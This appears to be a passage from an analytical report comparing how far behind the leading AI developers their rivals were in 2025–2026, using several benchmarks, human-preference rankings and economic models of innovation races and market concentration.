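Even Anthropic, the leader, was more than two months behind the trend line, because the line keeps rising between releases and no public model had set a new record since 9 June. After that date the line is an extrapolation, so the middle column compares developers with a frontier model that nobody had yet released. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had a negative lag when it was released in April 2026, with a score about 1.3 months ahead of the line.

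The right-hand column gives the shortest lags because it leaves out how long the leader's advance took to arrive. OpenAI was less than a point behind Anthropic, a gap equal to under three weeks of progress, but it had been behind for 84 days. The converted gap is better for comparing how different the models are, while the main method better shows how long a rival has had something that a developer could not match.

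The choice of trend line also matters for older or weaker models. Llama 4 Maverick scores below the start of the line for reasoning models, and extending that line backwards puts Meta 15 months behind on 31 August 2025. Epoch's line for models without reasoning, which rises more slowly, gives 11 months, close to the main method's 11.6. For the other four developers on that date, the trend line and the main method agree to within about a month, and both give four near-peers.

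### Chinese and open-weight developers

Some Chinese developers are also close to the frontier. On 1 September 2026 Moonshot had a score of 157.33 with Kimi K3, slightly above Google's best, and Alibaba had 156.42 with Qwen 3.8 Max. Both were ahead of xAI and Meta, and both had a lag of 5.9 months. DeepSeek, a third Chinese developer, was within 0.02 points of Meta. Counting every developer in the data raises the number of near-peers that day from three to five.

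Two earlier dates each had one near-peer from outside the five as well. In July 2024 it was the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large 2 had a lag of 3.7 months. In August 2025 it was Alibaba, whose best model then scored slightly higher than Anthropic's. Across all developers, the six-month count for the four dates is therefore one, five, five and five. The number of companies close to the frontier has hardly changed since mid-2024, although three different companies from outside the American five have been among them.

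The Chinese developers have usually been further back than they were in September 2026. Epoch AI, using data through December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out in July 2026, near the short end of that range.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or about seven points. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the comparison for the period since January and found a slightly larger gap of four months, or eight points.

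Those figures in months are hard to compare with the lags given earlier. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap is almost seven months, not four. Applying the main method to the best open-weight models between January and late May 2026 also gives an average lag of about seven months. Comparing the four-month figure with Google's 5.9 months would lead to the wrong conclusion that open-weight models were ahead of Google. The gap in points is safer to compare across studies.

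Tests outside the index tend to show a wider gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for popular benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far behind they are. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models from six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks.

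The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap for DeepSeek's V4 model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, attributes most of the difference to three of the nine benchmarks that CAISI used. The first is a set of hacking challenges, and CAISI ran only some of them and estimated the results for the rest. The second is private to CAISI. The third is the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboards. Interconnects estimates that open models have been roughly three to seven months behind closed ones on the ECI since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It describes both the CAISI and ECI results as incomplete because they rely on simple, standardised test set-ups.

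The presence of Moonshot and Alibaba supports the second premise of the argument from changing leads, that several developers can get near the top, and shows that companies outside the American five can do so. But neither has ever had the leading model on this index, and being six months behind is not evidence that a developer could take the lead.

### The count after September 2026

The September data stop just before a run of stronger models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 around 1 September, according to Latent Space (2026). Google made its larger advance in October, when Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Fable 5.1 was less than two months old on 23 October, so Google's lag was too, its shortest since February. Three developers now met even the three-month test, as in July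 2024, when the third was Meta rather than Google.

Google's long lag over the summer was therefore a poor guide to what it could build. Google's September score came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller models, and it had released no larger model with a higher score since Gemini 3.1 Pro in February.

The scores changed again in November. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a best score of 173 for any model and gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 156, up from 154.6 in the September data. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives xAI's July model 155, up from 153.9. Older scores had risen by about a point since September, and the best score by about ten. If Gemini 4 Argon stayed near 166, Google was seven points behind the leader, which is six months of progress at the ordinary rate, even though no rival had been ahead of it for more than about three months. The two measures differ because a large jump at the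 frontier widens the gap in capability at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

xAI and Meta are harder to place. Counting only the models in the September data, both would have been almost ten months behind on 1 December. To be a near-peer on that date, either company would have needed a model that scored at least 161.7 on the September scale, the score of GPT-5.5 Pro. That is about 5.5 points more than Grok 4.6 and 6.5 more than Muse Spark 1.2.

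Meta has since released two stronger models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, described Muse Spark 1.3 as competitive with Fable 5.1, which would put Meta well inside the six-month line, but The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* cautions that such comparisons are hard to check. Muse Wonder is stronger still, and Artificial Analysis' *Meta* gives it 44 points on a separate composite index, compared with 37 for Muse Spark 1.3. Points on that index do not convert into ECI points, so Muse Wonder's score does not show whether Meta has crossed the line. The count for late November 2026 is at least three, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are certain to be in it.

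## Other tests and human votes: where the leaders differ

In March 2026 OpenAI led the ECI, but its best model came fourth when the public voted for the answers they preferred. Votes, other composite scores and individual tests often have different leaders on the same day. In autumn 2026 Anthropic or OpenAI came first on nearly all of them, but which developer came third, and how far behind it was, varied much more.

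### Votes on Arena

Arena, a website once called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the differences between ratings have a meaning. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them, leaving out ties, is

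1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The March 2026 ratings below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The last column shows the formula's results.

| Developer | Rating | Points behind Anthropic | Anthropic's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51% |
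| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 | 72% |

A 22-point lead means voters would choose Anthropic's model over OpenAI's, which ranks fourth, about 53% of the time. Few users would notice a difference this small, but roughly 1,000 direct votes are enough to tell it from an even split, so a gap of this size can be real. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is smaller, and detecting it would take about 7,500 votes.

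Voters had a much clearer favourite in early 2023, when OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117. By the formula, OpenAI's model would have won 76% of the votes between the two. According to Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), the top model's rating was about 12% higher than the tenth model's in early 2024, but only 5% higher a year later. Percentages are a poor measure of these gaps because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentages without changing any predictions. With a top rating near 1,400, the two gaps correspond to the top model winning about 70% and 59% of votes against the tenth.

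Four of the five developers have held first place. OpenAI held it with GPT-4 in 2023 and o1-preview in autumn 2024, and Google took it with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have each led since then, according to Stanford HAI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also led Arena's live ranking for a few weeks in spring 2024, as did xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025, although xAI has never led the ECI.

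One reason for the difference is that many visitors ask everyday questions that several models answer well, so an agreeable manner can decide the vote. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about opinions on social media in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that few users set problems hard enough to test the best models, and that users' impressions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. They rate OpenAI's latest models very highly for ability and very poorly for pleasantness.

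### Llama 4 and private testing

A developer can also raise its rating without releasing a better model. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, but Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. Critics also suspected Meta of training the model on benchmark questions. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed the accusations.

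In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem went beyond Meta. Arena let developers test several versions in private and publish only the best result, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants before the release of Llama 4. They also objected that some developers received much more of Arena's voting data than others. They showed that training on such data improves a model's results on tests modelled on Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect that training.

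Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of five points. The highest rating will then be about eight points too high on average. Anthropic's lead over xAI in March 2026 was also eight points.

Arena rejected the criticism, replying that every developer was free to submit more models, so one that tested more often did not make the process unfair to the others. This reply addresses unfairness better than inaccuracy, because the ratings would still favour the developers that submit the most models. New votes after a release should gradually remove the effect of luck, provided that the developer releases the version Arena tested. An error of eight or ten points could reorder the top four of March 2026, but it could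 not explain OpenAI's lead in 2023 or Meta's distance from the others in 2026.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs tests itself and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. Unlike the ECI, this index is a weighted average of a fixed set of tests, nine in the current version. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the weight.

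The company has changed the tests repeatedly, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. When it introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The table gives each developer's best score on seven dates in 2026.

| Date | Version | Highest score | Some other developers |
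|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | OpenAI 50 | Anthropic 49, Google 48 |
| 9 June | 4.0 | Anthropic 65 | OpenAI 60 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Anthropic 60 | OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, xAI 54, Meta 51 |
| 1 September | 4.1 | Anthropic 66 | OpenAI 61, xAI 61 |
| 9 September | 4.3 | Anthropic 53, OpenAI 53 | Meta 48 |
| 27 October | 5 | Anthropic 58 | OpenAI 57, Google 50 |
| 17 November | 5 | Anthropic 65 | OpenAI 62, Google 60, Meta 44 |

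Google also led between the first two dates, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Gemini Takes the Lead*. That model never led on the ECI, where OpenAI was first throughout February. Anthropic took first place with Fable 5 in June and held or shared it on every later date in the table. On the ECI, however, OpenAI overtook Anthropic during the same summer and autumn.

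The clearest disagreement came in early September. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 on 1 September and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra at 61 two days later, while Epoch put Astra two points ahead. By 9 September, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had disappeared. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives both models 53, although neither model had changed.

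The company had revised its tests twice in those six days. Artificial Analysis (2026) first dropped a science test on which the best models' scores had approached the maximum, and added two tests of office work. Fable 5.1 led one of them, AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks. Astra led the other, GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, by 33% to 26%. The second revision added a harder test of command-line work, which Astra led by 59% to 52%. A seven-point lead on a test with a 10% weight adds only 0.7 points to the overall score, but several such changes in the same direction can decide who is first.

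The October revision had a larger effect on the gaps between developers. On version 4.3, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, five points behind Astra's 53. On version 5, Muse Spark's score fell to 37 and Astra's rose to 57, widening the gap to 20 points. The gap between the best models and the best open-weight models grew from three points to 12 at the same time, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

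Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight in version 5, up from 45%. If some developers tune their models to public tests, those developers would score lower on private ones. The new tests are also harder, and hard tests can separate models that score about the same on easy ones. The published totals do not show how much each cause contributed, but either would mean that the earlier versions made the field look closer than it was.

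### Who came third

On 1 September Google was third among the American developers on the ECI, and xAI was almost seven months behind the lead. On the Artificial Analysis scores for the same day, xAI was only 2.8 months behind, the same as OpenAI. That lag is counted from 9 June, the release date of Fable 5, which scored 62 and was the first rival model to beat Grok 4.6's 61 points. By the same calculation, Meta was three months behind on 9 September with Muse Spark 1.3, a model newer than Epoch's September data.

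By 4 September, Google had dropped to seventh among all developers on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies. It had led the index seven months earlier. Like Epoch's results, the index showed a few close competitors, but not the same ones.

Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* cited the index in August as evidence that xAI and Meta had returned to the top group. It also quoted a portfolio manager who did not think either had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee who felt the company was still behind. Such opinions are weak evidence, but Muse Wonder's score of 44 on version 5 of the index supports them, because OpenAI's September model scored 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

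Crowding at the top may be recent. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers, not including Google, with a model above 50 points on the index, up from two in early June. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two developers at a time had been at the front. A fixed threshold exaggerates such a change, because developers that have been approaching it for months can cross it within weeks of one another. But the top three models also came from three different companies and were within three points of one another.

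By November, Google had taken back third place from xAI and Meta. Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, above Claude Opus 5.5. The first rival model to beat it was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, so Google's lag on the index was less than three weeks. The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index now had the same top three developers.

### Long tasks and professional work

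METR's time horizons give another ranking. METR tests each model on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. In METR's original estimates, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, longer than that of OpenAI's o1, which led the ECI at the time. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November, although it never led the ECI.

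The lead in time horizons went back and forth between the same two companies, with Anthropic ahead at times when another developer led on the ECI. But METR's error ranges are very wide. The range for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, which included GPT-5's figure. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time, so a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot.

SemiAnalysis's GDPx is a harder and more varied test. Kan and colleagues launched it on 1 November 2026 with 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law, trading, biology and AI research itself. They left out fields such as government and real estate, so the ranking reflects their view of which work is important. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12%.

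By 26 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%. If every task counts equally, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is six tasks. On a test of this size, two equally good models would typically differ by almost four percentage points by chance, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Google's 8.4-point gap to OpenAI, about 17 tasks, is less likely to be due to chance.

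Kan and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are decisively ahead of everyone else. But the lead may be just a few months, because Opus 5.5, which beat Google's model, had come out only that autumn.

For Epoch, Hong tested six models on tasks from the organization's daily work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI, which did no better than the other four by this pass-or-fail standard. First place on a composite index does not necessarily make a model good enough to replace a rival's product, or a person, in a given job.

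### Mathematics and software

Epoch also calculates versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering, each from benchmarks in that subject. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Lee reports that it scored 164 in software, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. A composite with more software benchmarks could therefore have ranked Anthropic first overall from the same results.

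Anthropic's strength in software long predates those two models. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, Barry (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models did better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. The difference is probably real, because random error would sometimes favour software and sometimes mathematics.

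The weakness in mathematics has been less stable. Barry found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both from early 2026, scored within a point of their general score in mathematics, closer than earlier models had. According to Epoch AI, Fable 5 led FrontierMath, Epoch's own set of very difficult problems, in June. Astra set its record three months later. The lead in mathematics, like the overall lead, can evidently pass between the two companies within a few months.

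Even in software, the result depends on the kind of work. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, models that write and run code by themselves with tools from their developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led it in July with 80 points, three ahead of Fable 5. After a revision in September, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 62. But Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, even though it led GDPx overall. Anthropic's advantage in software is well supported as an average over many benchmarks, but it does not extend to every coding test.

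### Refusals and test set-ups

Some differences between rankings come from how testers handle refusals. Anthropic built Fable 5 with filters that block certain requests, mainly to prevent misuse. When a filter blocks a test question, the tester can send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis used the older model on roughly 8% of its tasks. The resulting score reflects what a customer would get, but it partly measures Opus 4.8.

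On GDPx, refusals lowered the scores of both leaders. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking that left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), the fields where filters sometimes intervene. It also gave partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI led both rankings. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, mainly because its rivals refused more often, according to Kan and colleagues.

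The software around a model can affect its score even more. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which the model keeps notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. If testers gave one developer's model the better set-up and its rival the standard one, the difference in scores could be larger than any real gap between the models.

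### The rankings in autumn 2026

The counts in the next table cover only the five American developers and include the leader. Those for the overall ECI and the Artificial Analysis index use the six-month test. The other counts are based on small gaps in score or, for GDPx, on the testers' judgement. The Arena result comes from a comparison by Improvado, a marketing software company, and covers Arena's ranking for agents instead of its main ranking.

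| Measure | Date | Leader | Developers close to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, overall | 23 October | Anthropic and OpenAI, level | 3 |
| ECI, mathematics | September | OpenAI | – |
| ECI, software | September | Anthropic | At least 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 9 September | Anthropic and OpenAI, level | At least 3 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 17 November | Anthropic | At least 3 |
| Artificial Analysis coding agents | 9 September | Anthropic and OpenAI, level | At least 2 |
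| Arena, agents | September | Anthropic, within the error range | At least 2 |
| GDPx | 26 November | OpenAI | 2 |
| Epoch's work trial | 17 November | None of six models passed | – |

Noise explains much of the disagreement about first place. Error ranges overlap on Arena, six tasks separate the leaders on GDPx, and two revisions erased a five-point lead on the Artificial Analysis index in less than a week. Many changes of lead on any single ranking are therefore too small to add much support to the argument from changing leads. The main exception is software, where Anthropic's advantage has lasted through several generations of models.

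All the measures support the claim that at least two developers can reach the top. Support for a third is weaker. On one index, the third developer was Meta or xAI in early September and Google by November, and on GDPx no third company was close. The five companies Sacks described as close competitors do not appear together on any of these rankings.

If AI comes to speed up AI research, a lasting lead in software may matter more than first place on an average of test scores, because much of that research is writing code and running experiments. Public rankings give only a partial view of such a lead, because independent testers cannot evaluate models that a company keeps from the public, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

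## Economic theory: what would make the lead rotate

Two developers can take turns in first place even if one always has the better technology, because the public sees each company's work only when it releases a model. A record of changing leads therefore limits how far apart the developers can be, but it does not show that they are equal. Economists' models of innovation races offer reasons why rivals might stay that close, and several also describe how the gap could widen.

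### Release dates and the technology gap

Suppose two developers each gain one point of capability a month. Every six months, each releases a model with its full current capability, and the follower's releases fall halfway between the leader's. The follower's internal capability stays a fixed number of months behind the leader's. This technology gap differs from the lag on the ECI, which compares only public models. The table gives the public scores for gaps of two and four months.

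| Month | Who releases | Leader's public score | Follower's score, two-month gap | Follower's score, four-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Leader | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 15 | Follower | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 18 | Leader | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| 21 | Follower | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| 24 | Leader | 24 | 19 | 17 |

With a two-month gap, the follower takes first place with each release and keeps it for three months, so each developer leads half the time. With a four-month gap, the follower never leads. Its lag in public scores would vary between three and nine months, although its laboratory is always four months behind.

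More generally, let the release cycle be *T* months and the technology gap *L* months. The follower's new model matches what the leader had *L* months earlier, while the leader's public model is *T*/2 months old. The follower therefore takes the lead whenever

*L* < *T*/2

If the gap is below this limit, each developer leads for an equal share of the time. On a six-month cycle, the record of who led and when would be the same for developers two weeks apart as for developers eleven weeks apart.

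The margins would differ, though. The follower takes the lead by *T*/2 − *L* months of progress and the leader regains it by *T*/2 + *L*, so half the difference between the two margins equals the gap. In the table, when the gap is two months, the follower wins by one point and the leader by five, and half the difference is two. On the ECI, rivals took the lead from OpenAI by a median of 1.2 points, and OpenAI took it back by a median of 2.2. Half the difference suggests that OpenAI was ahead by about two weeks of progress. Real releases are not evenly spaced and the scores have wide error ranges, so this estimate is compatible with no gap.

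When releases are uneven, a follower that takes the lead *s* months after the leader's last release must be less than *s* months behind. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 after 352 days, so Anthropic could have been almost a year behind OpenAI. Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days, so if that narrow lead was real, Anthropic was less than seven weeks behind. A change of leader was much stronger evidence of closeness in 2026 than in 2024 because release cycles had become shorter.

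More rivals also make it harder to take the lead. If three developers each release a model every six months, evenly staggered, a new model has to beat one that is only two months old. A fourth company could then stay three or four months behind for years and never lead. xAI and Meta's absence from the list of ECI leaders is therefore only weak evidence that they were far behind.

The model assumes that developers release their work as soon as it is ready. If the leader tests each model for two months longer than the follower, a follower four months behind will lead half the time, just as if it were two months behind. A leader can also cut a rival's lead short by releasing a finished model it has held in reserve. Korinek and Vipra noted in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that OpenAI had repeatedly released updates soon after another model displaced it from the top of Arena. This reduces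 the rival's days in the lead without changing the technology gap.

Developers must also choose release dates without knowing what their rivals have ready. *Preemption Games with Private Information* analyses such races, in which each firm's progress is secret and changes at random. A company may therefore release early because it fears being overtaken, which makes the release date weaker evidence of its technology than in the simple model.

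The lead can also keep rotating while a gap is growing. Suppose the gap between two developers starts at zero and grows by one month a year. On a six-month release cycle, they will share the lead equally for three years, and then the follower will never lead again. The only warning in the public scores will be that the follower's margin shrinks with each release. This is a problem for the third premise of the argument from changing leads, that several developers will remain able to reach the top.

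### Why a follower stays in the race

The release-timing model assumes that the follower keeps funding research. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) examined when a follower would do so. In their basic model, two firms compete for one patent, and each firm's chance of a discovery rises with its accumulated research experience. The race is profitable if only one firm takes part, but not if both stay in until the end.

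If the follower can never overtake the leader in experience, even a tiny head start decides the race. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. After that it will not quit, so the follower would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at the start to avoid the expense, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

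Competition returns when the follower has a chance to leapfrog the leader, that is, to become the favourite rather than just win by luck. This can happen when a project needs a preliminary discovery before the final one. The follower may make the preliminary discovery first and become the favourite, and the former leader may then drop out.

Secrecy also allows leapfrogging. In another version of the model, each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay and can take one or two steps in each period. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8, and two cost 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. Each firm does best by acting unpredictably. The leader takes a single step 40% of the time, and the follower drops out 76% of the time. The follower draws level in about 10% of cases and wins half of those. A follower two steps behind drops out immediately.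 The shorter the delay, the smaller the lead needed to end the race.

AI development has both features that permit leapfrogging. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, and a new training method can change which developer is most likely to win, as OpenAI's first reasoning models did in 2024. But a patent race has only one prize, whereas AI developers earn money from second place and can try again with each generation of models. Followers therefore have more reason to stay in, because a small head start is decisive only when the race cannot be profitable for both firms. This helps them only while their revenue or investors can cover the cost of the next model. If the prize is the first AI that can improve itself without people, the race would again resemble a patent race, because there might be no later round to win.

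### When the gap grows

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied whether the leader or the follower works harder when two firms compete over time. They found that an industry tends to move towards the position in which the firms' joint payoff, their profits minus the cost of their efforts, is greater. Suppose a firm that is ahead earns 60 and its rival earns nothing. If price competition is mild and level firms earn 40 each, joint profits are greater when the firms are level. If competition is fierce and level firms earn only 10 each, joint profits are greater when one firm is ahead.

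| | Mild price competition | Fierce price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Joint profit when level | 80 | 20 |
| Joint profit when one is ahead | 60 | 60 |
| Follower's gain from drawing level | 40 | 10 |
| Leader's loss if the follower draws level | 20 | 50 |
| A level firm's gain from moving ahead | 20 | 50 |

The gap tends to close under mild competition, because the follower has more to gain than the leader has to lose and so tries harder. It tends to grow under fierce competition, because the leader has more at stake. The cost of effort can reverse this. In some of Budd and colleagues' simulations, the follower worked harder even though every other influence favoured the leader. Their model therefore gives no general rule about whether leads grow or shrink.

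The same figures help explain a result in *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005). When competition is fiercer, a level firm gains 50 instead of 20 by moving ahead, but a follower gains 10 instead of 40 by drawing level. Competition thus encourages neck-and-neck firms to innovate and discourages followers. In the paper's model, as competition intensifies, innovation rises and then falls, and the average technological gap between leaders and followers widens. The paper reports that these predictions fitted British firms' patent data well.

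These economic models suggest that price wars make rivalry between AI developers less stable, because a developer that falls behind has less reason to pay for a recovery if drawing level would earn it little. Korinek and Vipra reported in late 2024 that, according to many observers, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

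One objection is that an AI developer can move ahead without first drawing level. In the release-timing model, a follower goes straight from second place to first, so it can compete for the leader's profit of 60 and not only for the 10 it would earn by drawing level. However, the higher profit is worth little if the next release takes it away within weeks. A stronger objection is that falling prices need not mean low profits, because the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen too. Developers with different strengths, such as software or mathematics, can also avoid competing only on price. Profit at parity is therefore the figure to watch under the theory, but it cannot be inferred from the price of a model.

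### Rising costs and the number of developers

The economist John Sutton studied industries in which companies can improve a product by spending more before they sell it. Much of this spending is a sunk cost, which a company cannot recover by leaving the industry. Sutton argued that a larger market need not support more companies in these industries, because the leading companies may spend more on quality, which raises the cost of keeping up.

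Suppose an industry earns 90 a year before development costs, and staying at the frontier costs each company 10. The industry can support at most nine companies. If earnings then double each year while the cost per company triples, there is room for six after one year and four after two, even though the market has quadrupled. Tripling is close to the historical rate in an estimate cited by Korinek and Vipra, which found that spending on computing power for frontier AI systems grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year over 15 years.

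In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) had concluded from similar reasoning that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, but answering one more question cost very little, so the company with the most customers had the lowest average cost. One model could also serve many industries, and newcomers would have to compete with the leader for scarce chips, data and researchers.

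The forecast soon looked doubtful. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra themselves described competition as fierce and counted 16 developers whose models surpassed the original GPT-4 on Arena. xAI had reached the top three there within 17 months of its founding. The count of 16 is weak evidence against the forecast, because GPT-4 was 20 months old by then and the 2023 paper had predicted strong competition behind the frontier. The paper was wrong about the frontier itself, where several companies were now close to one another.

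A fiercely competitive market can still become concentrated later. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with digital platforms, many of which had years of rapid entry and heavy losses, with every entrant hoping to be among the survivors, before a shake-out left one or a few dominant companies. In 2024 large technology companies hired the founders or staff of three smaller AI developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, in deals that Korinek and Vipra call acquisitions by proxy. They think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for these deals.

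The comparison with platforms has limits, since a social network becomes more useful as other people join, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other users. Data from customers can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such data can favour the firm that is behind, if each additional batch helps much less than the one before. The number of developers that the market can support depends on whether costs or expected profits grow faster, which Korinek and Vipra leave open.

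The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports more entry than Sutton's theory would suggest. It counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number that reach its "AI Economic Frontier", the set of best models available at each price, rose from two to eight in three years, and each stays there only a few months. A cheap model can reach this frontier without coming near the highest capability. Sutton's argument applies less to cheaper models because they need less spending. The OECD still expects growing risks from scarce inputs, large sunk costs and ties between suppliers and developers.

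### Diminishing returns to computing power

A developer that spends more should gain less from each additional dollar if returns diminish. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will bring cheap models close to expensive ones. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and use a standard formula:

loss = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

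Here *C* is the computing power used in training. No amount of computing power can bring the loss below 1.7, and doubling *C* reduces the part of the loss above 1.7 by only about 10%.

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold each year. Each year, hardware improves 1.4-fold and better algorithms make the same hardware 2.8 times as effective for both developers. The first developer's effective computing power therefore grows almost fourfold a year, and the second's about 14-fold. The difference in loss between their models grows for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero because both approach the same minimum loss.

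On these figures, the fixed-budget developer needs almost twice as long as the other to reach any given level, for example 5.8 years instead of three. Its lag in time keeps growing even as the difference in loss disappears. If near-peers are counted by how many months behind they are, the count could therefore fall while the models become harder to tell apart.

None of the five American developers has a fixed budget, so it is more relevant to compare companies whose spending grows equally fast. With 14-fold growth in effective computing power, a company with half the leader's computing power is about three months behind, and one with a tenth is about ten months behind. If spending stopped growing everywhere and only hardware and algorithms improved, the same companies would eventually be six and 20 months behind. Today's short lags may therefore be partly a temporary result of the spending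 boom, although the gap in capability would not change when the boom ended.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold for all kinds of training, because it assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, which limits how low their loss can go. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on model-generated data, so models can learn skills that human text does not contain. A small difference in loss might also decide which of two AI systems wins a contest between them.

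*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and two others, addresses part of this problem. It proves that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

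The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a lead is shrinking. Suppose one model makes an error on 1% of the steps in a task and its rival on 2%. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 90% and 82% of the time. If both error rates fall a hundredfold, the success rates rise to 99.9% and 99.8%, and the gap almost vanishes. But the better model can still complete tasks about twice as long. The longest task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to about 6,900, while its rival's grows from 34 to about 3,500.

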